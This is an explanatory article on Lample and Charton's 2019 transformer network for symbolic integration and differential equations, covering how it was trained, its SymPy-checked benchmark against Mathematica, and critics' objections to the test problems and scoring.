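# Lample and Charton's 2019 neural network for symbolic integration, and whether it outperformed Mathematica

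## How the network was built and trained to integrate

Symbolic integration is the task of finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. Numerical integration produces a number instead, such as the area under a curve between two points. Computer algebra systems have done symbolic integration since the 1960s. These programs, which now include Mathematica, Maple and the free SymPy, manipulate formulas using programmed rules and algorithms. In 2019 Guillaume Lample and François Charton, two researchers at Facebook AI Research in Paris, instead used a kind of neural network designed for translating between languages. They trained it on tens of millions of computer-generated problems with their answers, and reported that it solved more integrals and differential equations than Mathematica did.

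Lample and Charton submitted the work anonymously to a conference in September 2019. By the 27th, Pasechnik had sent a link to it to the developers of the computer algebra system Sage, in *Machine Learning people apparently built a symbolic integrator* (2019). *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019) came out under Lample and Charton's names on 2 December, and they presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) treats it as the start of a line of research in which a trained model produces the result of a symbolic computation directly, whereas most other work uses machine learning to guide an existing algorithm.

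### Why integration is harder than differentiation

Quanta Magazine's *Symbolic Mathematics Finally Yields to Neural Networks* (2020) repeats an old saying among mathematicians: "Differentiation is mechanics; integration is art." The saying is about elementary functions, which are built from $x$ and constants by arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and their inverses. Each way of combining these functions has its own differentiation rule, such as the product rule for $x^3\sin x$ and the chain rule for $\sin(x^3)$. Applying the rules repeatedly, from the outside inwards, gives the derivative, which is always elementary too.

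Integration has no such set of rules. No formula gives the integral of a product from the integrals of its factors, and a small change to a function can leave its integral with no elementary formula. The integral of $2x\,e^{x^2}$ is $e^{x^2}$. Without the factor $2x$, the function still has an integral, but no elementary formula expresses it. The same is true of $\log(\log x)$.

How could anyone know that no formula exists? The French mathematician Joseph Liouville supplied the key in the 1830s. He proved that if an elementary function has an elementary integral, that integral can contain, apart from new logarithms, only functions that in some sense already occur in the original. For $e^{x^2}$ this leaves a single possible shape, $r(x)\,e^{x^2}$, where $r$ is a ratio of polynomials. Differentiating that candidate and setting the result equal to $e^{x^2}$ gives the condition

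$$r' + 2x\,r = 1.$$

If $r$ is a nonzero polynomial, $2x\,r$ has a higher degree than $r'$ and a degree of at least one, so the left side cannot be the constant 1. If $r$ has a denominator that is zero at some point, $r'$ grows faster than $2x\,r$ near that point, so the two terms cannot cancel. Therefore no $r$ solves the equation. For $x\,e^{x^2}$, the right side becomes $x$, and $r = \tfrac12$ is a solution.

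The Risch algorithm, which the American mathematician Robert Risch developed in the late 1960s, makes this style of argument systematic. It treats the function as built from $x$ by adding one exponential, logarithm or root at a time. At each level it writes down the form an elementary integral would have to take, with unknown coefficients. It then differentiates that form, compares the result with the original, and either solves for the unknowns or shows that they have no solution. It can therefore prove that no elementary integral exists, which guessing cannot do. But a complete description takes more than 100 pages, and Lample and Charton noted that no current system implements all of it. Functions with roots cause much of the difficulty. In the thread that Pasechnik started, one participant said that FriCAS, a free system, had the most complete version.

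Checking an integral is far easier than finding one. If differentiating $F$, subtracting $f$ and simplifying leaves zero, then $F$ is an integral of $f$. For $x\sin x$ and the proposal $\sin x - x\cos x$, the derivative is $\cos x - \cos x + x\sin x$, and the difference is zero. Simplifying can be difficult because the same function can be written in different ways. For example, the derivative of $\tan x$ can be written as $1/\cos^2 x$ or $\tan^2 x + 1$, and software has to establish that these are equal. Nobody knows a procedure that always determines whether an expression built from elementary functions equals zero, so computer algebra systems rely on heuristics. If they fail to reduce the difference to zero, the answer may still be right.

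This imbalance suits a method that guesses. And guessing has some promise here, because integrals leave traces in their derivatives. Lample and Charton's example is an expression of the form $y\,y'\,(y^2+1)^{-1/2}$, whose integral is $\sqrt{y^2+1}$. With $y=\sin x$ it reads

$$\frac{\sin x\cos x}{\sqrt{\sin^2 x+1}},$$

and a student who has seen a few of these will suspect a square root in the answer. When $y$ is itself a long formula the pattern is much harder to spot. "Integration is one of the most pattern recognition-like problems in math," Charton told Quanta Magazine.

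### Turning formulas into sequences

Translation networks take in one sequence of symbols and put out another. A formula has to become a sequence first, and Lample and Charton got there by way of trees. In the tree of a formula, each operator or function is a junction, with the things it acts on hanging below it, and numbers and variables are the leaves. The tree for $2 + 3\times(5+2)$ is

```
  +
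 / \
2   ×
   / \
  3   +
     / \
    5   2
```

The operation that a person would carry out last, the addition of 2, stands at the top. To flatten the tree, write each junction before whatever hangs from it, going left to right. This is prefix notation, and it gives

`+ 2 × 3 + 5 2`

Parentheses are unnecessary because every operator takes a fixed number of operands, which leaves only one way to rebuild the tree. The first `+` takes 2 and the expression that follows, `×` takes 3 and the expression that follows, and the last `+` takes 5 and 2. Each symbol in the sequence is a token. An integer is written as several tokens, a sign followed by its digits, so 2354 becomes `+ 2 3 5 4`.

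A few conventions keep the match between formulas and trees one to one. Sums group to the right, so $2+3+5$ means $2+(3+5)$, and $-x$ becomes $-1\times x$. But $2+3$ and $3+2$ remain different trees, because the trees represent how formulas are written and don't encode which formulas are equal.

After this step, integration has the same form as translation, with the tokens of $f$ as the input and the tokens of an integral as the intended output. Facebook AI's *Using neural networks to solve advanced mathematics equations* (2020) compares numbers and variables to nouns and operators to verbs. The comparison is loose, but it explains why Lample and Charton could use a standard translation network without redesigning it. Networks that work directly on trees existed, but they were more complicated and much slower.

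### Three ways to make a training pair

A translation network learns from pairs of sentences, but this one needed millions of pairs of a function and its integral, more than any textbook contains. Lample and Charton started from random formulas with up to 15 operators. Each leaf was $x$ or a nonzero integer from −5 to 5, which makes 11 possibilities. The operators were four binary ones ($+$, $-$, $\times$, $/$) and 15 unary ones: exponential, logarithm, square root, and sine, cosine and tangent with their inverses, their hyperbolic versions and the inverses of those.

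The number of formulas grows fast. One with $n$ operators is either a unary operator on top of a formula with $n-1$, or a binary operator joining two formulas that have $n-1$ between them. If $E_n$ is the count, then

$$E_n = 15\,E_{n-1} + 4\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} E_k\,E_{n-1-k}, \qquad E_0 = 11.$$

That gives 649 formulas with one operator and 66,847 with two. At 15 operators the count is about $10^{34}$.

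To draw from this space evenly, Lample and Charton's program counts, before each choice, how many trees each option would still allow, and sets the odds in proportion. If it grew trees from the top with fixed odds of stopping at each point, it would produce some shapes much more often than others. With two operators to place, there are six possible shapes, two with a unary operator at the top and four with a binary one, so the program puts a unary operator at the top a third of the time. Once the shape is complete, the program fills in particular operators and leaves at random.

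A random formula is still only half of a pair. Lample and Charton had three methods for finding the other half.

*Forward generation* treats the random formula as the problem and hands it to a computer algebra system, SymPy, to integrate. One of their examples is

$$f = \frac{x(x+4)}{x+2}, \qquad F = \frac{x^2}{2} + 2x - 4\log(x+2).$$

If SymPy fails, the program discards the formula, so the training set can contain only problems that existing software already solves. The method is also slow because large expressions take a long time to integrate. It tends to produce short problems with long answers. For instance, the integral of $x^3\log(x^2)^4$ has five terms, each with a different power of the logarithm.

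*Backward generation* treats the random formula as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem. From $F = x\tan^2 x$ comes

$$f = \tan^2 x + \frac{2x\tan x}{\cos^2 x}.$$

This always works, takes almost no time and needs no integration software at all. Facebook AI's account notes that engineers sometimes call such tasks trapdoor problems, since they are easy in one direction only. The product and chain rules copy pieces of a formula as they go, so derivatives tend to be longer than the functions they come from, and backward generation favours long problems with short answers: 70 tokens in and 21 out, on average. Simple problems with long answers hardly ever turn up. The integral of $x^3\sin x$ is

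$$-x^3\cos x + 3x^2\sin x + 6x\cos x - 6\sin x,$$

and a random generator would have to hit on exactly those four terms, with those coefficients, to produce the pair.

*Generation by parts* fills some of that gap. It uses the rule for integration by parts, which for two functions $F$ and $G$ with derivatives $f$ and $g$ states

$$\int Fg = FG - \int fG.$$

The program draws $F$ and $G$ at random and looks up $fG$ among the problems whose integrals it already has. If $fG$ is there, the rule gives the integral of $Fg$. For example, if $F = x$ and $G = -\cos x$, then $f = 1$ and $g = \sin x$. The integral of $fG = -\cos x$ is known to be $-\sin x$, so the integral of $x\sin x$ is $-x\cos x + \sin x$. The new pair joins the collection, where it can help produce others, so the program can work up to functions like $x^{10}\sin x$ without calling an integrator. If it finds neither $fG$ nor $Fg$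 in the collection, it draws two new functions.

Integration by parts produces problems as short as those from forward generation, with answers closer in length to those from backward generation. Lample and Charton describe the method as comparable to forward generation in their main text, but as between forward and backward generation in an appendix. The appendix description fits the average lengths better.

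| Training data | Pairs | Mean length of problem (tokens) | Mean length of answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 | 49.6 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| By parts | 20 million | 17.5 | 26.4 |
| ODEs, first order | 40 million | 123.6 | 23.0 |
| ODEs, second order | 40 million | 149.1 | 24.3 |

The limit of 15 operators applies only to the random formula. The expression computed from it can be much longer, with up to 450 tokens in backward problems and 508 in forward answers.

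Before training, the program simplified the formulas, reducing $x+1+1+1+1+1$ to $x+5$ and $\cos^2 x+\sin^2 x$ to 1, so that the network would not have to learn to produce the longer forms. It left $\sqrt{(x-1)^2}$ alone because that equals $x-1$ only when $x$ is at least 1. It also deleted formulas longer than 512 tokens and those containing terms such as $\log 0$ or $\sqrt{-2}$.

### Differential equations made from their solutions

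An ordinary differential equation (ODE) relates an unknown function $y$ of one variable to its derivatives, and its order is the order of its highest derivative. Solving an ODE is usually harder than integrating, but the backward trick still works if one starts from a solution and derives an equation that it satisfies.

A first-order ODE normally has a whole family of solutions, which differ in the value of a constant $c$. So the program takes a random formula and puts $c$ in place of one leaf. Lample and Charton work through the case

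$$y = x\log(c/x).$$

Solve this for $c$:

$$c = x\,e^{y/x}.$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to $x$. The left side is a constant, so its derivative is zero, and the right side gives

$$0 = e^{y/x}\left(1 + y' - \frac{y}{x}\right).$$

The exponential is never zero and can go. Multiplying what remains by $x$ leaves

$$xy' - y + x = 0,$$

an equation with no trace of $c$ in it, which every member of the family solves. The method needs a formula that one can solve for $c$, and $c\log(x+c)$, for example, is not one. Letting $c$ occur only once avoids the difficulty, because every operator in the set has an inverse and the program can undo them one after another until $c$ stands alone.

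For second-order equations, the program does this twice, with two constants. From $y = c_1e^x + c_2e^{-x}$, it solves for $c_2$ and differentiates, which leaves an equation containing $c_1$, $y$ and $y'$. Solving that for $c_1$ gives $c_1 = \tfrac12 e^{-x}(y'+y)$, and differentiating again gives $y'' - y = 0$. The intermediate equation had a solution for $c_1$ only about half the time, and the program skipped the other cases.

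The program also combines constants to simplify expressions. In $x + x\tan(3) + cx + 1$, the first three terms are all multiples of $x$, and $c$ can take any value, so the program shortens the expression to $cx + 1$.

### The network

The network is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017. Its encoder takes in the tokens of the problem, and its decoder produces the answer one token at a time. The network represents each token as a list of 512 numbers. Each layer updates every list by mixing in information from the lists of other tokens, with weights that depend on what those tokens are, so a square root near the start can affect how the network processes a cosine fifty tokens later. Each layer has eight "attention heads" that compute separate mixes in parallel, and there are six layers. This was a modest size even in 2019, but Lample and Charton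 tried larger networks and found no improvement.

During training, the network receives a problem and the beginning of its known answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the correct token more probable. Lample and Charton used Adam, a standard procedure, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and 256 equations at a time. They did not program the product rule or any other rule of calculus into the network. They trained the same design separately for integration and for each order of ODE, and for integration they also trained versions on different mixes of the three kinds of pairs.

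### Candidate answers, and who checks them

The trained network gives probabilities for the next token at each step, and a decoding procedure has to turn these into a complete formula. The simplest procedure is to take the most probable token each time. This can go wrong early, when a slightly less probable token would have led to a much better formula.

At each step, beam search with a beam size of 10 extends the ten most probable partial answers by every possible next token and keeps the ten best results. It ends with ten finished candidates, ranked by probability with an adjustment for length so that long formulas are not ranked lower merely for having more tokens. Lample and Charton used beam sizes of 1, 10 and 50. A beam size of 1 means always taking the most probable token.

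SymPy then checks all the candidates. For an integral, it differentiates each one and compares the result with the original function. For an ODE, it can also compare a candidate with the stored solution, but a correct solution can take different forms. The equation $xy' - y + x = 0$ has the stored solution $x\log(c/x)$. The network might produce $x\log c - x\log x$, which is the same expression expanded, or $cx - x\log x$, which matches only after renaming the constant. In the second case, SymPy substitutes the candidate into the equation and tests whether both sides agree. A sequence that isn't a valid formula, such as `+ 2 × 3` with an operand missing, counts as wrong, though the network rarely produced one.

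A problem counts as solved if any candidate passes. Considering more candidates makes little difference for integrals, because the top one is nearly always right on problems like those used in training. For second-order ODEs, however, going from one candidate to 50 nearly doubles the share solved. Lample and Charton state that the external software, not the network, ensures that a solution is valid.

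The system therefore used SymPy throughout. Within days of the paper's submission, Richard F. (2019) pointed out on the mailing list of Maxima, another computer algebra system, that the method relied heavily on SymPy just to simplify the random expressions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2019) went further in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, calling the system "entirely dependent on pre-existing, sophisticated, software for symbolic mathematics". This accurately describes how the system works, though some parts depend on such software less than others. Backward generation and generation by parts use it to differentiate and simplify, and only forward generation needs it to integrate.

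Because the network proposes answers and SymPy only checks them, the system cannot show that a function has no elementary antiderivative. Every problem in the integration training data has an elementary answer, and the network always produces candidates. Given $e^{x^2}$, it would produce candidates and SymPy would reject them all. A user would see the same result for a solvable integral that the network had missed. A complete Risch algorithm would return a proof that $e^{x^2}$ has no elementary antiderivative.

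## The case that it outperformed Mathematica

Lample and Charton's claim concerned solvable integrals, although their system could not recognise an unsolvable one. In the abstract of *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, they wrote that their results "outperform commercial Computer Algebra Systems such as Matlab or Mathematica". Mathematica's integrator draws on decades of work by specialists. The network was a standard translation model that started with no rules of calculus, and neural networks of the time still struggled to add and multiply whole numbers. SymPy had to confirm each solution, so nearly right answers did not count. The network still solved more integrals than Mathematica, even when it could submit only one candidate.

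### The test on 500 problems

Lample and Charton compared their model with Mathematica on 500 integrals, 500 first-order ODEs and 500 second-order ODEs, because running Mathematica on their full held-out test sets of 5,000 problems would have taken too long. All the integrals came from backward generation. Forward-generated integrals would have been pointless to test, since a computer algebra system had already solved every one of them.

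Lample and Charton converted each problem from prefix notation to ordinary notation and gave it to Mathematica 12.0. They allowed 30 seconds per problem and counted a timeout as a failure. Mathematica used `Integrate` for the integrals and `DSolve` for the ODEs. They also gave the integrals to Maple 2019 and Matlab R2019a, but published no ODE scores for either. They accepted an answer from these systems only if it contained no special functions or unsolved integrals.

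| Solver | Integrals solved (%) | First-order ODEs (%) | Second-order ODEs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica (30 seconds) | 84.0 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Maple | 67.4 | – | – |
| Matlab | 65.2 | – | – |
| The network, beam size 1 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 40.8 |
| The network, beam size 10 | 99.6 | 94.0 | 73.2 |
| The network, beam size 50 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 81.0 |

Mathematica missed 80 of the 500 integrals. The network missed eight when it was allowed one candidate answer per integral, and two when it was allowed ten. Davis, whose review is mostly critical, accepted these figures and called the result "an impressive accomplishment, as far as it goes".

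Shafiq and colleagues point out that the scores don't distinguish timeouts from wrong answers, and that only the network should give wrong answers. This matters less to a user than it might seem, because when SymPy rejects a wrong candidate, the user gets no answer, just as with a timeout.

Lample and Charton wrote that the network significantly outperformed Mathematica "on all tasks". For second-order ODEs, this is true only when the network generates 10 or 50 candidate solutions. With one candidate, the network solved 204 equations and Mathematica solved 308. They wrote that extra candidates matter because second-order equations have more equivalent solutions. Presumably the network then splits its probability among many correct formulas, so an incorrect one can rank first.

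One equation that neither Mathematica nor Matlab could solve was

$$3xy\cos x - \sqrt{9x^2\sin^2 x+1}\;y' + 3y\sin x = 0.$$

Collecting the terms in $y$ and dividing gives

$$\frac{y'}{y} = \frac{3\sin x + 3x\cos x}{\sqrt{(3x\sin x)^2+1}}.$$

The numerator is the derivative of $3x\sin x$, so the right side has the form $u'/\sqrt{u^2+1}$ with $u = 3x\sin x$, and its integral is $\sinh^{-1}u$. The solution is therefore $y = c\,e^{\sinh^{-1}(3x\sin x)}$, which the network found with a beam size of 1. The equation is easy to solve once this pattern is spotted, and Lample and Charton had hoped a network could spot such patterns.

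### Would more time or a different sample have changed the result?

Thirty seconds sounds short for a hard integral. Lample and Charton reran Mathematica on the 500 integrals with other limits:

| Time limit | Solved (%) | Stopped without an acceptable answer (%) | Timed out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 77.8 | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 seconds | 82.2 | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| 30 seconds | 84.0 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
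| 1 minute | 84.4 | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 minutes | 84.6 | 13.8 | 1.6 |

Raising the time limit from 30 seconds to three minutes let Mathematica solve three more integrals. Of the 77 it still failed to solve, it had stopped without an answer on 69 and was still running on eight. Solving those eight would have raised its score to 86.2%. Time was therefore not the main obstacle for integrals. Lample and Charton published no such figures for ODEs, so a longer limit might have narrowed the gaps there.

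Chance is another possible explanation, since a different 500 problems would have given somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a solver that succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ problems, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 1.6 percentage points for Mathematica's 84.0% on integrals and 0.6 for the network's 98.4%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.7 points. The difference is 14.4 points, more than eight times as large, so luck in the choice of problems cannot explain it.

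The first-order result at beam size 1 is much less secure. The network led by 4.0 points, with a standard error of 2.6. If the two solvers were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight. On the full 5,000 first-order equations, the network scored 77.6% at beam size 1, almost the same as Mathematica's 77.2% on the 500. Lample and Charton described the two as on a par at that setting. At beam size 50, the network led by 19.8 points, nearly ten standard errors.

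For second-order equations, which system scores higher depends on the number of candidates the network generates. It trails Mathematica by nearly seven standard errors with one candidate and leads by nearly seven with 50.

These calculations are rough because both solvers faced the same problems. A better test would count the problems that only one of them solved, but Lample and Charton published only totals. This could matter for the 4-point lead, which amounts to 20 equations. That lead would pass the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance if the two solvers had different outcomes on fewer than about 100 of the 500 equations. No reasonable count would overturn the result for integrals.

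### Evidence that the network did more than repeat its training data

Lample and Charton argued that the network had not simply memorised its answers, because a training set held about $4\times10^7$ examples, while the space of possible expressions held about $10^{34}$. The network could have seen only a tiny fraction of these expressions, yet it solved nearly all the held-out integrals.

That means the network could not have memorised every possible formula. The argument is weaker for short formulas, since only 66,847 have exactly two operators and a training set of 40 million could contain most of them. Many longer test problems may still have closely resembled training problems.

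Their experiment with SymPy is more interesting. They trained one version of the network only on forward-generated pairs, so SymPy had solved every integral in its training data. If the network could only imitate SymPy, it should have failed wherever SymPy did. But it solved some integrals that SymPy could not, including

$$\int \left(x^2(\tan^2 x+1) + 2x\tan x + 1\right)dx = x^2\tan x + x.$$

This is a good example of why integrating a sum one term at a time can fail. The middle term, $2x\tan x$, has no elementary integral of its own. Neither does the first term, but integrating it by parts gives

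$$\int x^2(\tan^2 x+1)\,dx = x^2\tan x - \int 2x\tan x\,dx,$$

and the leftover integral cancels the one from the middle term. A solver that recognises the whole expression as the derivative of $x^2\tan x + x$ never meets the difficulty.

Lample and Charton gave several examples of problems that this version of the network solved but SymPy, which had supplied its training answers, did not. They did not report how many there were. SymPy was still the better integrator overall. It solved 30% of the backward-generated test set, while the network solved 17.2% with 50 candidate answers per problem.

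They also found that the network could write the same solution in several ways. For the first-order equation

$$162\,x\,y'\log x = 81y\,(\log x - 1) - 2y^3(\log x)^2,$$

its ten most probable candidates were all valid. Among them were

$$\frac{9\sqrt{x}}{\sqrt{c+2x}\,\sqrt{\log x}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{9}{\sqrt{\frac{c}{x}+2}\;\sqrt{\log x}}.$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second expression by $\sqrt{x}$ gives the first. Other candidates had $c+1$ or $2c$ in place of the constant $c$, which gives the same family of solutions. Lample and Charton called the network's ability to produce equivalent expressions "very intriguing", since they had not trained it to do so.

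This example is suggestive, but it is a single equation, and Lample and Charton did not report how often all ten candidates were valid. There is also a less impressive explanation. The training answers probably included both $\sqrt{a}\sqrt{b}$ and $\sqrt{ab}$ in different problems, so the network could have learned to produce either form without representing that they are equal.

### How Facebook and Quanta Magazine presented the result

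On 14 January 2020, Facebook AI (2020) announced "the first AI system that can solve advanced mathematics equations using symbolic reasoning". It reported that the network scored 99.7% on integrals, 94% on first-order ODEs and 81.2% on second-order ODEs. These scores came from 5,000 problems with 50 candidates, but Facebook AI compared them with Mathematica's scores on 500 problems and described both as results on the same problems. This understated the network's result on first-order ODEs, since it had scored 97.0% on the 500 equations that Mathematica also attempted.

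The claim about speed is harder to defend. According to Facebook AI, the network usually answered within half a second, whereas the three conventional programs needed several minutes and sometimes ran out of time. But Mathematica solved 389 of the 500 integrals within five seconds, which is 92% of those it solved within three minutes. Lample and Charton published no timings for Maple or Matlab. They wrote that the network typically found a solution in less than a second, so it may well have been faster, but their data do not support a gap as large as half a second versus several minutes.

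On 20 May 2020, Quanta Magazine published an article by Stephen Ornes that presented the work as a breakthrough on a task that had long been difficult for neural networks. It quoted two researchers who admired the work. Jay McClelland, a Stanford psychologist who uses neural networks to model how people learn mathematics, said that the networks "could solve problems that were beyond the scope of the rule-following machine system". Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, praised the clever way Lample and Charton had posed the problem. Zaremba had worked on a related problem in 2014, when he and two colleagues trained neural networks to choose rules for simplifying formulas.

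McClelland's statement is correct for the test problems if "the rule-following machine system" means the versions and functions that Lample and Charton ran. Ornes also quoted Roger Germundsson of Wolfram, which makes Mathematica, who objected to the direct comparison, and the mathematician Frédéric Gibou, who doubted that the network would work beyond "some chosen problems".

Quanta Magazine put the training data at about 200 million examples, while Facebook AI put it at roughly 100 million. The sets in the paper total 160 million, half integrals and half ODEs. Lample and Charton also publicly released larger sets with about 250 million pairs, but neither Quanta's figure nor Facebook AI's matches that total.

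No single network trained on the whole collection. The version compared with Mathematica was probably the one trained only on 40 million backward-generated pairs, because the scores on 5,000 backward-generated integrals match.

### Was it the first?

Peter Luschny quoted Facebook AI's opening sentence in a computer algebra newsgroup the next day, and the first reply was "Whats so 'first' about this. Is this a joke?" Readers there knew that programs had been doing symbolic integration for almost sixty years and that the earliest came from artificial intelligence research.

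James Slagle wrote one of them, SAINT, for his doctorate at MIT under Marvin Minsky. In *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (1961), Slagle presented it as a "symbolic automatic integrator". In a later journal article, he reported that it had solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's first-year calculus examinations, taking an average of two minutes each. He concluded that "pattern recognition is of fundamental importance", much as Charton would say decades later.

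SAINT broke an integral into easier ones and searched among them for a way to solve it. Joel Moses, another of Minsky's students, wanted a program that would quickly choose a method, as an expert does. His *Symbolic Integration* (1967) described the resulting program, SIN, which solved all 86 problems from a set on which SAINT had solved 84.

SIN first looked for a part of the formula whose derivative also appeared as a factor. In $x\,e^{x^2}$, for example, the derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$, which matches the factor $x$ apart from a constant. Substituting $u=x^2$ leaves $\tfrac12\int e^u\,du$. By Moses's count, this step alone solved half of the problems SAINT had attempted. SIN could also determine that $e^{x^2}$ has no elementary integral, which Lample and Charton's system could not do. A companion program, SOLDIER, solved 67 of 76 first-order differential equations from a textbook, in about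 five seconds each.

Facebook AI's claim is therefore wrong as worded, unless "advanced" excludes everything these programs could solve. Its post also said that people had considered such problems out of reach for deep learning. This narrower claim is closer to what was new. Shafiq and colleagues credit Lample and Charton as the first to use transformers to do symbolic computations directly.

Even this claim is slightly too broad. Lample and Charton's review of earlier work cites David Saxton and colleagues, who had already used transformers in 2019 to simplify formulas and differentiate polynomials. Lample and Charton can still claim the first transformer to integrate elementary functions and solve ODEs symbolically.

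## Whether the comparison was fair to Mathematica

Lample and Charton used the same program to make the network's training problems and the 500 test integrals, but Wolfram had built Mathematica's integrator for the integrals its users need. Critics objected to this choice of problems within weeks of the paper's submission, and later questioned the scoring rules, the narrow range of the test and the absence of stronger competitors.

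### Long problems with short answers

Davis objected mainly to backward generation. Differentiation makes most formulas longer, and nested ones much longer. His example is $\sin(\sin(\sin(\sin x)))$, which has the derivative

$$\cos(\sin(\sin(\sin x)))\cdot\cos(\sin(\sin x))\cdot\cos(\sin x)\cdot\cos x.$$

In prefix notation, sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))) takes 5 tokens and its derivative takes 17. With ten nested sines, the function takes 11 tokens and the derivative 74, because the derivative's length grows roughly as the square of the function's. Davis noted that many of the test problems had about 120 tokens but much shorter answers. He called this "a really special class" and thought it understandable that Mathematica's developers had not made it a priority.

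The integrals that users care about look different from those in Lample and Charton's test. Maplesoft, the company behind Maple, tests its integrator on a collection that grew partly out of users' requests and bug reports. Barket, England and Gerhard (2023), in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, found 8,174 problems in it where both the integrand (the function to integrate) and the integral were elementary. The integrands averaged 2.59 operands and the integrals 6.52, so by this rough measure the answers were larger than the problems, whereas in Lample and Charton's test they were smaller.

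Lample and Charton had a good reason to leave forward-generated problems out of the comparison, since software had already solved them. That reason doesn't apply to the problems generated using integration by parts, which were short and which no integrator had produced, but they left those out too. They reported the network's scores on a held-out test set of 5,000 of these problems, but didn't report any for Mathematica.

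Lample and Charton could also have used problems from elsewhere. Richard Fateman, a Berkeley computer scientist who had worked on Maxima's ancestor, Macsyma, posted as rjf in the thread that Pasechnik started. He said that a fair comparison would use a test set from an existing computer algebra system or from Rubi, a rule-based integrator whose developers have collected about 72,000 integration problems, many from textbooks and papers.

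Davis suspected that the network also had a subtler advantage. The derivative of $f(g(h(x)))$ is a product of three factors, which can appear in six orders, and a given differentiation program will probably always use the same one. That consistency would not have helped Mathematica, but the network could have learned to rely on it, since the order was the same in training and testing. Davis noted that Lample and Charton did not seem to have tested whether it did.

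### Sums that cannot be integrated term by term

Fateman had a more specific explanation for Mathematica's failures. The product and quotient rules produce sums, so the derivative of a random formula is very likely to be a sum. Computer algebra systems usually try to integrate a sum one term at a time, which can fail, as the example with $x^2\tan x + x$ in the previous section showed.

His example was $e^{-x^3}/x^4$. Its derivative is

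$$-\frac{3e^{-x^3}}{x^2} - \frac{4e^{-x^3}}{x^5},$$

and neither term has an elementary integral. As in the earlier example, integrating one term by parts leaves an integral that cancels the other.

Liouville's approach avoids the problem by treating the sum as a whole. Here the only possible shape is $r(x)\,e^{-x^3}$, with $r$ again a ratio of polynomials, and the condition on $r$ is

$$r' - 3x^2r = -\frac{3}{x^2} - \frac{4}{x^5},$$

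and $r = 1/x^4$ is a solution. With only one of the two terms on the right, the equation has no solution.

Fateman's argument plausibly explains why Mathematica lost, but it doesn't excuse the loss, because these integrals have short elementary answers that a better integrator would find. When asked whether FriCAS was an exception to his description, Fateman said he did not know its methods. Backward generation produces such sums in large numbers, and his stronger argument was that this does not reflect the integrals applied mathematicians need. He did not examine the 80 integrals that Mathematica missed, so nobody knows how many fit his explanation.

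### Generators based on integration theory

Barket, England and Gerhard have tried to produce better problems. They found that Lample and Charton's methods favoured pairs in which the integrand and integral had very different lengths, and produced many integrands that differed only in their coefficients. Gerhard works at Maplesoft, which makes Maple, one of the systems that lost the comparison, but anyone can check the team's criticisms of the data.

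Some kinds of integrand were also nearly absent. Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, gave the example

$$F = \frac{1}{\log x} + \frac{1}{\log^2 x}, \qquad F' = -\frac{1}{x\log^2 x} - \frac{2}{x\log^3 x}.$$

Differentiating a fraction raises the power of the logarithm in its denominator, so $F'$ has no term with a plain $\log x$ in the denominator. The generator could produce such a term only by adding $\log(\log x)$ to $F$, which contributes $1/(x\log x)$ to the derivative. A random generator is unlikely to add a logarithm that matches the denominators already in the formula.

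The team's first generator, from 2023, uses the Risch algorithm. It writes an integrand with unknown coefficients, follows the algorithm's steps to find which coefficients allow an elementary integral, and then chooses values that meet the conditions. A small case shows the idea. Suppose the integrand is $(ax^2+b)\,e^{x^2}$. An elementary integral would have to be $cx\,e^{x^2}$ for some constant $c$, and its derivative is $(2cx^2+c)\,e^{x^2}$. So the integral is elementary only if $a=2b$. Choosing $b=1$ gives the pair

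$$f = (2x^2+1)\,e^{x^2}, \qquad F = x\,e^{x^2}.$$

The team's implementation handled exponentials and logarithms but not roots, and it kept denominators simple.

The 2024 generator starts from the answer, as backward generation does, but it uses the form that Liouville's theorem gives for elementary integrals:

$$v_0 + c_1\log v_1 + \dots + c_m\log v_m.$$

The generator builds a fraction for $v_0$ and then takes some of the logarithms' arguments from the factors of its denominator. In the example above, it can choose $(\log x+1)/\log^2 x$ as the fraction and add $\log(\log x)$. Differentiating the sum gives the missing kind of integrand. The generator can also combine terms over a common denominator, which gives some control over the lengths of the problem and the answer.

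Barket and colleagues wanted varied data for machine learning and for testing integrators. Their work shows that the original problems covered only part of what is integrable. They did not rerun the 2019 comparison, so their work does not show how Mathematica and the network would score on the new problems. Including those problems in the training set might also have helped the network.

### Correct answers that counted as failures

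When Fateman gave his example to Maxima, it returned

$$\Gamma\!\left(-\tfrac13,\,x^3\right) + \tfrac43\,\Gamma\!\left(-\tfrac43,\,x^3\right).$$

Here $\Gamma(s,z)$ is the incomplete gamma function, a special function defined as the integral of $t^{s-1}e^{-t}$ from $z$ to infinity. Fateman tested the answer numerically and found that it seemed to equal $e^{-x^3}/x^4$. For positive $x$, this is easy to prove. The function satisfies

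$$\Gamma(s+1,z) = s\,\Gamma(s,z) + z^s e^{-z}.$$

Setting $s=-\tfrac43$ and $z=x^3$ turns Maxima's answer into the short one.

Lample and Charton did not test Maxima, but its answer would have scored zero because they did not accept special functions. This rule is defensible, since every test integral had an elementary answer, and someone who asks for an integral and receives two incomplete gamma functions would reasonably consider the problem unsolved. But the rule also meant that Mathematica's score measured how often it found an elementary answer, a stricter standard than correctness.

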